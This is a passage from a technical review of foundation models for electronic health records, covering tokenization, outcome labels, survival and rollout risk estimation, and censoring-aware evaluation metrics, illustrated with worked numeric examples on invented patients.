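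Adding information about time made little difference. Compared with a model given only the order of events, adding the patient's age in days improved performance by 0.003, while inserting tokens for elapsed time reduced it by 0.003. The tasks were yes/no predictions, mostly about the rest of a hospital stay, and 44 of the 74 concerned abnormal laboratory results. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much timing matters for predicting a disease over five years, and they may overstate the value of encoding laboratory numbers well.

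When the group moved the models to MIMIC, joint tokens kept their advantage of 0.008, but the benefits of the other two choices were no longer statistically significant. MIMIC doesn't record order and collection as separate events, so the third choice could help little there. Its benefit at SickKids also needs careful interpretation, because an order without a result reflects one hospital's working habits as much as the patient's health. Such an order shows what a doctor currently suspects, as with the scan ordered for the man with yellowing skin, and is legitimate information at prediction time.

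All three gains are small, and the statistical tests account for variation across tasks but not across repeated pretraining runs. But each comparison averages over four pairs of models, so a single lucky training run is unlikely to explain the gains.

Tokenization also affects how much of a patient's history fits into a model. In *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026) processed MIMIC-IV with two tokenizers. The median record was 338 tokens long with the first and 512 with the second. Their models could take 2,048 tokens, which was too few to fit the full record for 14.2% of patients with the first tokenizer and 22.2% with the second.

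### Writing codes out as text

A language model can process a diagnosis code such as E11.9 without having it in a predefined list if it receives the description "type 2 diabetes mellitus without complications" instead. Hegselmann and colleagues tested this by turning each patient's record into a list of descriptions, such as a test's name with its unit and value. They gave the list to Qwen3-Emb-8B, a general language model that converts text into an embedding, and then fitted a linear probe for each task.

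On EHRSHOT, a benchmark with 15 tasks and 6,739 Stanford patients, the language model and CLMBR-T-Base both averaged an AUROC of 0.769. This is a strong result for a model with no pretraining on patient records, especially since CLMBR-T-Base came from the same health system as the test patients. However, a model built on counts of medical codes and values reached 0.777 with all the training data, so the best single-model score required neither form of pretraining. Combining the outputs of the language model and CLMBR-T-Base gave 0.788, which suggests that each captured information the other missed.

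In the UK Biobank, the language model scored 0.751 and CLMBR-T-Base 0.736. To find out whether vocabulary explained the difference, Hegselmann and colleagues repeated the test with the language model limited to the codes that CLMBR-T-Base could use. Its score fell to 0.743, so about half of the lead came from using more codes. The rest could come from differences between the models in size, design or training.

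Encoding the EHRSHOT examples with this method took almost 22 hours, compared with six minutes for CLMBR-T-Base. To save space, the list included only the most recent occurrence of each code, so a later high blood sugar result replaced a patient's first one. Adding dates lowered the average slightly, from 0.769 to 0.765, which makes the model an awkward starting point for time-to-event prediction.

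PORTER combines text with an ordinary event model. A language model converts each event description into numbers once, and a separate model, pretrained on patient records, processes the sequence. Laboratory values take another route. Where a reference range is available, Guo and colleagues replace the result with its position in the range:

position = (result − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

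With a range of 4.0% to 5.6%, the woman's HbA1c of 7.0% has a position of 1.88. Converting the result and both limits to mmol/mol gives the same position, so the unit doesn't matter. When there is no range, PORTER uses the logarithm of the raw number, which does depend on the unit.

The group compared PORTER with a fixed-vocabulary model of the same design. They also trained a version that gave each description a random list of numbers, which identified the description but carried no information about its meaning. The table shows average AUROCs:

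| Test | PORTER | Random version | Fixed vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SickKids, standard names | 0.884 | 0.879 | 0.884 |
| Same patients, hospital's own names | 0.848 | 0.780 | Not possible |
| MIMIC | 0.823 | 0.812 | 0.810 |

The middle row is the cleanest test of coding differences, because the patients, events and outcomes stay the same and only the names change. A fixed-vocabulary model trained from scratch on the hospital's own names reached 0.873, and Guo and colleagues report that PORTER recovered 97.1% of this. That percentage is correct but overstates how well PORTER handled the new names, because the random version reached 0.780 with almost no recognisable names, presumably from laboratory values, timing and the number of events. PORTER closed 73% of the gap between 0.780 and 0.873. It also needed a new regression for every task, fitted to labelled patients whose records used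 the new names.

Text can also blur distinctions that codes preserve. *Generalistic or Specific Embeddings, Which is Better?* (2026), a study of coding in languages other than English, gives the example of brucellosis caused by *Brucella suis* and by *Brucella melitensis*. The Spanish descriptions are nearly identical, but the codes are not interchangeable. This mix-up might hardly affect a predicted risk, but confusing a heart attack with a family history of one would matter far more.

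In *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions across countries*, Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues (2026) used text-based code representations to transfer a model from Britain to Finland and the United States. *Semantic Models Improve EHR Risk Transfer*, a trade-press summary, notes that the method lacks detailed timing and needs recalibration in new populations. Disease rates can differ between countries even when the codes have a shared meaning.

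Asking a language model directly for a yes or no answer has worked less well. *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) reports F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity. The best language model scored 0.254 for predicting death in intensive care, barely above the best conventional time-series model at 0.251. For predicting pancreatic cancer within a year, which depends on a longer and sparser history, it scored 0.179, while a model based on event counts scored 0.314.

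### From codes to an outcome

Better inputs don't help if the benchmark's outcome labels are wrong. The simplest label relies on a single code, so anyone with E11.9 is counted as having type 2 diabetes. A phenotype definition requires more evidence. For type 2 diabetes, Pang and colleagues require a diagnosis together with either a diabetes drug or a raised HbA1c. The woman qualifies because her HbA1c was 7.0%. Simvastatin would not have counted as a diabetes drug, since it treats cholesterol.

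The same definition would miss her elsewhere if an outside laboratory had done the test and she was managing her diabetes through diet. Her record would then contain only the diagnosis, and the benchmark would count her as healthy. The UK Biobank data that Hegselmann and colleagues used included no laboratory values, so nobody could have qualified through a blood test.

Disease definitions in the same benchmark can also differ greatly in strictness. For stroke, Pang and colleagues require an I63 code from an emergency visit or hospital stay, which excludes old strokes recorded at a clinic check-up. For lupus, a chronic immune disease, Jeanselme and colleagues require a suggestive symptom or treatment followed by a diagnosis within 90 days. Other researchers had checked that definition against patients' charts. The definition of coeliac disease requires only a diagnosis code. A model's lower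 score on one disease may therefore come from a less reliable label.

A disadvantage of stricter definitions is that they may select patients who are easier to predict, because people with a diagnosis, a drug and several test results tend to have more advanced disease and regular care. The input can also overlap with the outcome. On 25 September 2017, the woman's record already contained her raised HbA1c, and she needed only the diagnosis code to become a case. A model predicting on that day would already have half of the definition in its input.

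Laboratory outcomes also depend on local rules. The Toronto group defined abnormal results by each hospital's own reference ranges, so the same task can have different thresholds at SickKids and in MIMIC. This matches how each hospital would interpret a result, but part of any change in score between them may come from the difference in thresholds.

### The date of diagnosis and the start of disease

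Time-to-event prediction also needs a date, and the first code usually comes after the disease began. The woman's HbA1c was 6.1% in March 2016 and 7.0% in September 2017. We know only that she crossed the diabetes threshold of 6.5% at some point in those 19 months, which statisticians call interval censoring. If her HbA1c rose at a steady rate, she crossed the threshold around 10 November 2016, almost 11 months before her diagnosis.

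If a model predicts her risk on 1 January 2017, the benchmark treats her as free of diabetes and places the event nine months later, although she probably has the disease already. The benchmark therefore scores the model on when her doctor will find the disease, which depends on when she next has a blood test. A clinic hoping to find undiagnosed patients may want exactly this prediction, but it is misleading if read as a forecast of when diabetes will begin.

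The delay between the start of a disease and its first diagnosis code depends on the disease. Someone with a major heart attack usually reaches hospital within hours, so the code's date is close to the event, but high blood pressure can go unnoticed for years. How often patients are tested can also differ between groups, so a model may predict an earlier "onset" for some people only because they see doctors more often.

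Changes in coding can make an existing disease look new. If a definition included the ICD-10 code E11.9 but not the ICD-9 code 250.00, thousands of Americans with long-standing diabetes would appear as new cases in late 2015. The same error can occur when a patient with an existing disease first visits a new hospital. Requiring two years of earlier records reduces this error if doctors would have recorded the disease during those years.

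### How label errors change the score

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 patients have a disease, and a benchmark's label for it has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. The label correctly identifies 70% of the patients with the disease, or 700 people, and wrongly includes 1% of those without it, or 990 people. Despite the high specificity, only 41% of the patients labeled as cases have the disease.

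If the errors are unrelated to the model's predictions, they pull the AUROC towards 0.5:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p − q)

Here p is the share of labelled cases who have the disease, and q is the share of labelled controls who have it. In the example, p is 0.414 and q is 0.003. A model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score only 0.66. Changing one condition at a time shows which errors matter most:

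| Prevalence | Label's sensitivity | Label's specificity | Labelled cases who are ill | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 99% | 41% | 0.66 |
| 1% | 100% | 99% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 1% | 70% | 99.9% | 88% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 70% | 99% | 89% | 0.84 |

When a disease is rare, removing most of the false cases helps more than finding every true one. This is a good reason for a case definition to require a second piece of evidence, even if it then misses some patients. False cases also matter less in an at-risk cohort where the disease is more common.

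Label errors raise a score when the model can predict the errors. Imagine that most of the 990 false cases are people who visit doctors often and acquire a code during an investigation that finds nothing. A model that has mainly learned who visits doctors might have an AUROC of 0.60 for telling true cases from controls, but 0.90 for telling false cases from controls. Ignoring the few missed cases among the controls, its measured score is

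0.414 × 0.60 + 0.586 × 0.90 = 0.78

This score is higher than the 0.66 of the model that was much better at predicting the disease, so a hospital that chose between them on the published score would pick the model that predicts the disease less well.

Missed diagnoses can inflate a model's measured accuracy in the same way. People who rarely see a doctor have short records, get a low predicted risk and are less likely to be diagnosed even when they are ill. If their illness goes undiagnosed, the benchmark counts the low prediction as correct. Training on more patients from the same hospital would not remove this error, because the new labels would miss diagnoses for the same reasons.

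Jeanselme and colleagues compared model performance across patients with low, medium and high use of healthcare. This comparison can show whether a model ranks patients less accurately in some groups, but it can't detect unrecorded disease because it uses recorded diagnoses for all three. Finding unrecorded disease requires evidence from outside the codes, such as a review of full patient charts or, for people who were never tested, a new examination.

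## How a pretrained model produces a risk over time

A pretrained model outputs a list of numbers describing the patient, or probabilities for the next events in her record. Converting this output into a risk over time, such as the two-year risk of a heart attack, takes a further step, so a benchmark score measures the model and that step together.

MOTOR has its own way of producing survival curves, but Jing and colleagues didn't use it when they compared MOTOR with their own model. Instead, they trained DeepHit, a survival network from 2018, on MOTOR's representation of each patient. Their score for MOTOR could therefore differ from the published model's score, even on the same patients.

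Researchers mostly get a risk from a pretrained model in one of three ways. They fit a survival model to the pretrained model's representation of the patient, simulate the patient's future many times, or query the pretrained model directly for the risk of a given outcome within a given horizon.

### A separate hazard for each period

MOTOR divides the time after the prediction into periods and estimates a constant hazard for each. The integral in the earlier formula for the survival function then becomes a sum over the periods:

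S(t) = exp(−Σ λₚuₚ)

where λₚ is the hazard in period p and uₚ is the part of that period that falls before t. Suppose the woman's hazard of a heart attack is 0.02 per year in the first year and 0.04 in the second. Her chance of avoiding one for two years is exp(−0.06), or 94.2%. A constant hazard of 0.03 would give the same two-year figure but would put more of the risk in the first year.

Training looks for the hazards that make the observed records most likely. In each period, a patient contributes

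λ^δ × exp(−λU)

where U is the time she was under observation in that period, and δ is 1 if she had the event in it and 0 if she did not. Suppose her record stops after 20 months with no heart attack. Her contribution is exp(−0.02 × 1) × exp(−0.04 × 8/12), or 0.954, which is the probability of getting that far without one. If she has a heart attack at 20 months, the formula multiplies this by 0.04, the hazard at that moment.

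If all patients had the same hazard, the best-fitting hazard would be the number of events divided by the total time under observation. In the earlier example, 55 patients entered the second year and 5 had heart attacks. If the heart attacks came halfway through the year on average, the patients were under observation for 52.5 years in total. The hazard is then 5/52.5, or 0.095 per year, and the chance of avoiding a heart attack that year is exp(−0.095), or 90.9%. The Kaplan-Meier figure, 50/55, is also 90.9%.

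MOTOR's hazards also depend on the patient. Steinberg and colleagues calculate them as

log λₖₚ = Mₚ · βₖ

Here Mₚ is a list of numbers that the model derives from the patient's record for period p, and βₖ is a list of weights for outcome k. The weights are the same in every period, on the assumption that a disease's risk factors mostly stay the same over time. A new outcome therefore needs only one new list of weights, which is all that a linear probe fits. Fine-tuning the whole model instead raised the C-index by at most 0.013 in 12 comparisons, so the choice between the two methods matters little here.

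Pretraining applies the same formula to 8,192 codes at once. Steinberg and colleagues excluded the codes for their six test diseases, along with related concepts. MOTOR was therefore not trained to predict the time to a heart attack code until the team fitted weights for it. This exclusion makes the evaluation a stricter test of how well the representation transfers to new outcomes.

The team also dropped some censored patients from its task data because they carry little information. This reduces the observed time but not the number of events, so it raises the estimated hazards unless something corrects for it. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this bias might affect their results. I expect it to distort the absolute risks more than the ranking of patients.

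### Predicting a test's date and result together

MOTOR's curves describe when the next blood test will happen but not what it will show. ORA, the objective that Jing and colleagues developed, covers both with a table for each code. The rows are periods, the columns are ranges of values, and each cell holds the probability that the next such event falls in that period and range. For the woman's next HbA1c, a much smaller version with invented numbers might look like this:

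| Time of next HbA1c | Below 6.5% | 6.5% or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Within 6 months | 10% | 25% |
| 6 to 12 months | 15% | 20% |
| After 12 months | 10% | 5% |

The remaining 15% is the chance that she has no further test. If her next test comes after eight months with a result of 7.2%, training increases the 20% probability in the matching cell. If the record gives the test's date but no result, training increases the row total of 35%. If her record ends after a year without a test, training increases the probability that she is tested later or never, which is 100% − 70%, or 30%. A diagnosis has no numerical value, so its table has a single column.

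When a record ends partway through a period, the formula approximates by treating the whole period as free of the event. For example, it counts a patient who leaves after seven months as having gone a full year without a test, which lowers the estimated probabilities somewhat.

The joint table can capture a link between the timing of a test and its result. In this example, a test in the first six months has a 71% chance of a high result (25 of the 35 percentage points), compared with a third for a test after a year. This is plausible, since doctors order tests sooner when they expect a problem.

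SurvivEHR, an earlier model for primary-care records, uses a competing-risk approach in which all codes compete to be the next event. If the woman's hazard is 2 per year for a clinic visit and 0.03 per year for a heart attack, the chance that the heart attack comes first is 0.03/2.03, or 1.5%. This isn't her two-year risk, because a heart attack can also follow the visit. As Jing and colleagues describe it, SurvivEHR multiplies two probabilities for each event:

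p(time | code, history) × p(value | code, history)

The second comes from a normal distribution fitted for each code. Multiplying the two assumes that a test's timing and its result are unrelated once the code and the patient's history are known. Under this assumption, 59% of the tests in the table above would come back high regardless of when they took place.

Jing and colleagues also criticise this approach for handling simultaneous events poorly. Such events are common in hospital data. In the NYU Langone records that Gao and colleagues used, an average visit contains 11 tokens, so most gaps between consecutive events are zero.

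### How much ORA improves predictions

Jing and colleagues tested ORA on 15 prediction tasks: seven yes/no outcomes, the time to four diagnoses after a hospital stay, and four laboratory results four hours ahead in patients with sepsis. They ran all 15 tasks on data from Columbia and all but the two coeliac disease tasks on MIMIC-IV. Every pretrained model had around 120 million parameters. For the final step, they all used logistic regression for yes/no tasks, DeepHit for time-to-event tasks and linear regression for laboratory results.

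For the time-to-event tasks, the team reports a time-dependent C-index, which measures how often the model assigns the higher risk to the patient with the earlier event. ORA averaged 0.815 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.780 for the best earlier model. At Columbia, ORA averaged 0.755 and SurvivEHR's objective 0.753, but SurvivEHR's objective did better on heart attack, stroke and fatty liver disease. ORA's narrow lead there comes entirely from coeliac disease, where it scored 0.743 and SurvivEHR's objective 0.681, each with an uncertainty of about 0.03.

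The team also ran a cleaner comparison, keeping the tokenizer and the Transformer architecture fixed and changing only the objective. Averaging its results by type of task gives:

| What the model learns to predict | Yes/no tasks, AUROC (MIMIC-IV / Columbia) | Time-to-event tasks, C-index (MIMIC-IV / Columbia) | Laboratory results, R² (MIMIC-IV / Columbia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next code | 0.776 / 0.792 | 0.735 / 0.674 | 0.31 / 0.44 |
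| Time to each code | 0.795 / 0.823 | 0.817 / 0.732 | 0.33 / 0.43 |
| Time and value (ORA) | 0.800 / 0.834 | 0.815 / 0.755 | 0.42 / 0.51 |

For time-to-event tasks, most of the improvement comes from simply including times in training. Adding values as well made no real difference on MIMIC-IV and gave a gain of 0.023 at Columbia, about half of it from coeliac disease. The case for ORA's joint table is stronger for laboratory results.

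Other details mattered as much as the objective. MOTOR also learns the time to each code, yet it averaged 0.777 on MIMIC-IV, 0.040 below the time-only model in the table. Replacing the Transformer with Mamba, an architecture for long sequences, lowered ORA's average on MIMIC-IV from 0.815 to 0.790.

ICareFM, whose training objective is the time until an abnormal measurement, did better than ORA on laboratory results. It explained 84% of the variation in platelet counts on MIMIC-IV, compared with 61% for ORA, and was the best of the Transformer models on all four laboratory tasks at Columbia. But its objective leaves out diagnoses and procedures, and it did worse than ORA on every yes/no and time-to-event task.

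Repeating the patient's last platelet count explained 91%, more than any of the pretrained models. Repeating the last value also did best for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, on MIMIC-IV. One likely reason is that the tokenizer sorted all values into broad bins, so the models never received the exact last result. For glucose and oxygen on MIMIC-IV, which change faster, repeating the last value did worse than predicting the average for everyone.

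### Simulating the future

A generative model simulates a patient's future by drawing the next event from its predicted probabilities, adding it to the record and repeating until the simulated time reaches the prediction horizon. The estimated risk of a heart attack is the share of these simulations, called rollouts, that contain one.

With 64 rollouts, the lowest possible estimates are 0, 1/64 and 2/64, or 0%, 1.6% and 3.1%. Many diseases have a two-year risk well below 1.6%. If the woman's true risk is 0.2%, the chance that none of the 64 rollouts contains a heart attack is 0.998⁶⁴, or 88%. The table shows how this chance varies with the true risk, assuming that the model simulates it perfectly:

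| True risk | No event in 64 rollouts | No event in 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 97% | 88% |
| 0.2% | 88% | 60% |
| 1% | 53% | 8% |
| 5% | 4% | Almost 0% |

Most low-risk patients therefore tie at zero, and so do many patients with several times their risk. If one group has a true risk of 0.2% and another has 1%, exact risks would rank every patient in the second group above every patient in the first. With 64 rollouts, the chance of correctly ranking a random pair, one from each group, is only 0.68, counting ties as half. Estimating risk by counting rollouts can therefore produce a low AUROC even when the model is perfect.

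Pancreatic cancer is an extreme case. In the two-year test by Gao and colleagues, it appeared in 0.05% of prediction windows, and all three rollout models had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.50.

More rollouts give finer estimates, but they require a lot of computation. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* reports that reproducing the pipeline of one published study took more than 1,500 hours on A100 graphics processors. This would be a serious obstacle in intensive care, where doctors may want a new estimate every hour.

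### Getting more from each rollout

Counting discards most of the information in a rollout. Before drawing each event, the model calculates a probability for every possible next event, including a heart attack. Two estimators, SCOPE and REACH, use these probabilities directly.

SCOPE adds up the heart-attack probabilities along the rollout, stopping if a heart attack occurs. Suppose a rollout has three steps with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.2%, and no heart attack. Counting heart attacks gives 0, while SCOPE gives 0.7%. Two low-risk patients who would both score zero by counting can therefore get different estimates from SCOPE.

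The sum is correct on average because each rollout can contain at most one first heart attack, so the chances of it occurring at each step add up to the total chance. The chance at each step is the model's probability at that step, averaged over all rollouts, counting zero for rollouts that have ended or already contain a heart attack.

REACH bans heart attacks from the simulation and rescales the probabilities of the other events. It still records the original heart-attack probability p at each step and calculates

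risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

This also gives 0.7% for the same three probabilities. The formula resembles MOTOR's survival curve, but it uses one hazard per simulated event instead of one per period.

The two estimators differ more at high risks. With probabilities of 30%, 50% and 40%, SCOPE gives 120%, which can't be a probability, while REACH gives 79%. Capping SCOPE at 100% fixes this, but the estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be correct on average.

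Unlike SCOPE, REACH is also guaranteed never to have a higher variance than an ordinary estimate. The randomness in an ordinary estimate comes partly from the path that the simulated patient takes and partly from whether a heart attack occurs on that path. REACH removes the second part by calculating the risk along each path exactly. This reduces the variance by the average of r(1 − r) divided by n, where r is the REACH risk for one path and n is the number of rollouts. However, REACH has to redo part of any rollout that contains the outcome, separately for each outcome, whereas SCOPE can use one set of rollouts for all of them.

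*Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* tests SCOPE and REACH on predictions made 24 hours into a hospital stay, with 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV and 10 at the University of Chicago. It measures how many tokens each estimator must generate to stay within 0.01 of the AUROC from 100 ordinary rollouts. The median reduction in tokens was 2.5-fold for SCOPE and 2.7-fold for REACH on MIMIC-IV, and slightly more than threefold for both in Chicago.

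For severely high sodium and very low potassium on MIMIC-IV, SCOPE needed 85 times fewer tokens, equivalent to one rollout instead of 85. This figure slightly overstates SCOPE's advantage because, for rare outcomes, even 100 ordinary rollouts fell short of the accuracy the model could reach, so their accuracy was easy to match.

Neither method saved anything for admission to intensive care on MIMIC-IV. Earlier events in the simulated record usually signal such an admission, so little uncertainty remains once those events have been simulated. Both methods also require the outcome to be a single token. A definition of diabetes that combines a diagnosis with a drug or a blood test would first need its own token in the training records.

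### More rollouts did not close the gap

RAVEN, the next-visit model from NYU Langone, produces a risk score in a single step. Gao and colleagues compared it with three models that used 64 rollouts each, all with the same vocabulary. The table shows AUROCs averaged over seven diseases:

| Model | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | 0.780 | 0.752 |
| Next token, fixed order within a visit | 0.642 | 0.638 |
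| Next token, any order within a visit | 0.662 | 0.659 |
| Next token and time gap | 0.626 | 0.639 |

To test whether the rollout models needed more rollouts, the team varied the number from 4 to 256 for five of the diseases at five years. Performance mostly levelled off between 32 and 64, and even with 256, no rollout model matched RAVEN on any disease. For common diseases, this is fairly good evidence that coarse estimates were not the main problem. Heart failure, for instance, appeared in 4.2% of the five-year windows, so 256 rollouts should contain it about 11 times for an average patient.

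The simulated futures may be poor. Two of the rollout models generated events every three months, whatever the patient's usual pattern of visits. The third generated the time gaps between events but stopped after 512 tokens, or around 46 average visits. For a patient who sees doctors often, the simulation could end before the five years are up.

The way rollouts were counted also didn't quite match the task. A rollout counted as positive if it contained the disease at any point after the first year, even if the disease had first appeared in month six. The test excludes real patients diagnosed that early.

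The comparison therefore shows that RAVEN's whole procedure worked better than these three, but not that simulation is inherently worse. Gao and colleagues didn't try SCOPE or REACH, which might help most with pancreatic cancer because its five-year prevalence is 0.15%. At that rate, about two thirds of average-risk patients would still have an estimated risk of zero after 256 rollouts, so the model couldn't rank them against each other.

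### Asking about a single date

During pretraining, RAVEN receives the date of the next visit and predicts which codes that visit will contain. To get a two-year risk, Gao and colleagues set the date of the next visit to two years ahead and combine the model's outputs for the codes that define the disease. This takes one pass through the model and requires no labelled examples.

The benchmark tests predictions of whether a first diagnosis will appear during a period, while RAVEN estimates which codes will appear at a single visit on a given date, assuming no visits before then. Moving that date further away can lower the score, because someone who doesn't need a doctor for five years is probably in fairly good health.

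How the team combines the codes moves the score further from a probability. The model has a logit, or log-odds, for each code, and the team adds these up and converts the total back to a number between 0 and 1. If a disease has two codes, each with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one of them is between 1% and 2%, but adding the logits gives 0.01%. A disease can get a tiny score just because it has many codes.

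Gao and colleagues queried RAVEN at one, two, three, four and five years to check whether its scores behaved like cumulative risks. A cumulative risk cannot fall as the horizon lengthens, because a heart attack within two years is also a heart attack within three. The share of prediction windows in which the score never fell ranged from 19.9% for prostate cancer to 47.1% for heart failure. Between one horizon and the next, the score fell in 15.9% to 33.2% of cases. Five scores in random order would avoid any fall only once in 120 times, so RAVEN's scores are far from random. Even so, in most prediction windows the scores fell at least once and could not all be cumulative risks.

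If the woman's scores were 3% at two years and 2% at three, her risk during the third year would be −1%. Such scores can't produce a valid survival curve or hazard. The AUROC doesn't reveal the problem, because it measures how well the scores rank patients at one horizon at a time. Gao and colleagues therefore describe the output as a score for ranking patients, not a cumulative risk.

They also gave MedGemma, a medical language model, each patient's record as text and asked it for a probability. Averaging 50 answers per patient gave an AUROC of 0.659 at two years. In preliminary tests on prostate cancer, asking for a probability worked better than having the model write out a future record and searching that record for the disease.

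### Asking about a period

*EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the type of question usually used in benchmarks. Each query specifies a code and a period, and the model estimates the probability that the code appears in the patient's record during that period. Pretraining used 5 million combinations of a patient, a prediction time and a series of random periods lasting from a day to five years. A period can also start or end with an event, such as hospital discharge.

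A risk that the model predicts directly still needs a correction for censoring. In the earlier example of 100 patients, 40 of whom leave after a year, the heart-attack code appears in 10 records. A perfectly trained model would therefore predict a risk of 10%, below the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 13.6%.

To draw survival curves, Chandak and colleagues therefore query the model for the probability that the event appears by each time and for the probability that the record ends by then. They use the answers to estimate the hazard:

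λ(t) = F′(t)/R(t)

F′(t) is the rate at which recorded events accumulate, and R(t) is the share of similar patients who are still under observation without the event. In the second year of the example, recorded events accumulate at 0.05 per year while R(t) falls from 0.55 to 0.50. Dividing F′(t) by R(t) gives a hazard of about 0.095, and the two-year risk is then 13.6%, the correct value. This calculation still assumes that censoring is uninformative.

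Many of the team's yes/no tasks handle censoring and death differently, because the query specifies that the patient neither dies nor leaves observation during the period. The answer is then a risk among patients who stay alive and under observation, and a doctor can't know in advance who they will be.

EveryQuery's predicted risks were much more consistent across horizons than RAVEN's. The predicted risk never fell as the horizon lengthened for 98.5% of patient-code pairs in MIMIC-IV and 87.5% in NWICU, a smaller intensive-care dataset from Northwestern. Training on whole periods probably explains much of the difference. But Chandak and colleagues ignored falls of up to 0.1 percentage points, which is generous for rare outcomes because even a drop from 0.20% to 0.11% wouldn't count. Gao and colleagues report no such allowance for RAVEN, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

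The team compared EveryQuery with a rollout model on MIMIC-IV, NWICU and records from a large academic medical centre. On yes/no tasks, EveryQuery's average AUROC was 0.849 on MIMIC-IV and 0.836 at the medical centre, which was 0.143 and 0.127 higher than the rollout model's. On time-to-event tasks, its C-index was higher by 0.164 on MIMIC-IV and 0.071 at the medical centre. The differences on NWICU were small and not statistically significant. The rollout model needed 582 times as much computation per prediction as EveryQuery.

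EveryQuery's lead over the rollout model tended to be largest for rare outcomes, but part of it may come from ties that SCOPE or REACH could have broken. The rollout model used only 20 rollouts per patient, so a patient with a true risk of 1% would have an 82% chance of scoring zero. For some common outcomes, the rollout model did better. In one task at the medical centre, 73% of patients had another outpatient visit within a year, and EveryQuery predicted this with an AUROC of 0.543, compared with 0.720 for the rollout model.

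## Scoring predictions when follow-up is incomplete

To score a predicted two-year risk, an evaluator has to know what happened to the patient during those two years. Many records end too early to show this, and how a benchmark handles them can affect the score more than the choice of model does.

### Dropping patients or counting them as healthy

As the earlier example of 100 patients showed, a yes/no benchmark can get the risk wrong whether it drops patients who leave early or counts them as a "no". Pang and colleagues dropped them for readmission. *Machine Learning Incorporating Host Factors for Predicting Survival in Head and Neck*, a cancer study, also dropped them from its tests of survival at one to five years. Chen and colleagues counted them as a "no". Either choice can also distort the AUROC.

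Suppose a model sorts 200 patients into a high-risk half and a low-risk half. Over two years, 30 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients have a heart attack, with half of each group's heart attacks in each year. With complete follow-up, the event rate is 20% and the AUROC is 0.66. Now suppose that at the end of the first year, one group loses to follow-up 60% of its patients who have not had a heart attack. Those who leave have the same future risk as those in their group who stay.

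| Who leaves | Event rate and AUROC if dropped | Event rate and AUROC if counted as "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20.0%, 0.66 | 20.0%, 0.66 |
| 57 low-risk patients | 25.9%, 0.58 | 18.5%, 0.69 |
| 51 high-risk patients | 20.8%, 0.72 | 15.5%, 0.60 |

The model and the patients' true outcomes are the same in every row, but the AUROC ranges from 0.58 to 0.72. When low-risk patients leave, dropping them lowers the score because it removes controls that the model had ranked correctly. Counting them as "no" raises the score, because three of the 57 later have heart attacks that the benchmark doesn't record, and the model had given all three a low risk. When high-risk patients leave, dropping them raises the score and counting them as "no" lowers it.

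Requiring complete follow-up excludes patients who leave early, so the remaining sample depends on why people leave. The effect is probably small when predicting readmission within 30 days, since few patients have time to move away. It could be much larger when predicting a disease several years ahead. Pang and colleagues state that their benchmark doesn't address the effect of censoring, and they plan to add time-to-event scores that adjust for it.

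### Giving more weight to the patients who stay

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, or IPCW, lets the patients who remain stand in for similar patients who left. If G(t) is the probability of still being under observation at time t, a patient whose outcome becomes known at time t gets the weight

w = 1 / G(t)

In the second row of the table, 38 of the 95 low-risk patients who had no heart attack in the first year stay for the second. Their G is 0.4, so each of them counts as 2.5 people. The two heart attacks among them count as five, and the 36 patients without one count as 90. Everyone else keeps a weight of 1. The event rate is 20% and the AUROC is 0.66, the same as with complete follow-up.

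This works because the weights take the risk group into account. If an evaluator instead estimated one G for everybody, the weight would be 1.46, because 123 of 180 patients stayed. The event rate would be 22.4%, and the AUROC would remain at 0.58. For this reason, *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2025) recommends weights that depend on patients' characteristics, but standard software usually estimates a single curve for the whole test set.

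Weights also become unstable when few patients remain under observation. If 2% remain after 15 years, each one counts as 50, and a single heart attack can move the score. The usual remedy is to choose a cut-off time in advance and ignore events after it.

### Six patients, seven scores

Several scores use the timing of events as well as whether they occurred. They can be computed by hand for six invented patients:

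| Patient | What happened | Predicted risk by year 1 | By year 2 | By year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heart attack at 1 year | 10% | 30% | 33% |
| 2 | Left at 18 months | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| 3 | Heart attack at 2 years | 4% | 20% | 35% |
| 4 | Heart attack at 3 years | 12% | 25% | 30% |
| 5 | No heart attack in 4 years | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 6 | No heart attack in 4 years | 2% | 5% | 8% |

**Harrell's C-index** is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient with the earlier event has the higher predicted risk. As scikit-survival's *Evaluating Survival Models* explains, a pair is comparable if the patient with the shorter observed time had the event. Patients 1 and 2 are comparable because patient 2 was still under observation when patient 1 had a heart attack. Patients 2 and 3 are not, because nobody knows whether patient 2 had a heart attack first. Ten of the 15 pairs are comparable.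 Ranking patients by predicted two-year risk puts nine of those ten in the right order, which gives a C-index of 0.90. Ranking them by one-year risk puts only seven in the right order, which gives 0.70.

**Uno's C-index** weights each pair by 1/G², with G taken at the time of the earlier event. G is squared because both patients had to stay under observation until then. When patient 2 left, four of the five patients under observation stayed, so G is 0.8 afterwards. Pairs in which patient 3 or 4 has the earlier event therefore get a weight of 1/0.64, or 1.56. The index is 11.25/12.81, or 0.88.

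**Antolini's C-index**, a time-dependent version, doesn't require the evaluator to choose one risk per patient. It compares the two survival curves at the moment of the earlier event:

P(S(Tᵢ | patient i) < S(Tᵢ | patient j), given Tᵢ < Tⱼ)

For patient 1 this means one-year risks, for patient 3 two-year risks, and for patient 4 three-year risks. Patient 1's one-year risk of 10% is below patient 4's 12%, so that pair is ranked incorrectly. The pair of patients 3 and 4 is also ranked incorrectly. The other eight pairs are ranked correctly, so the score is 8/10, or 0.80.

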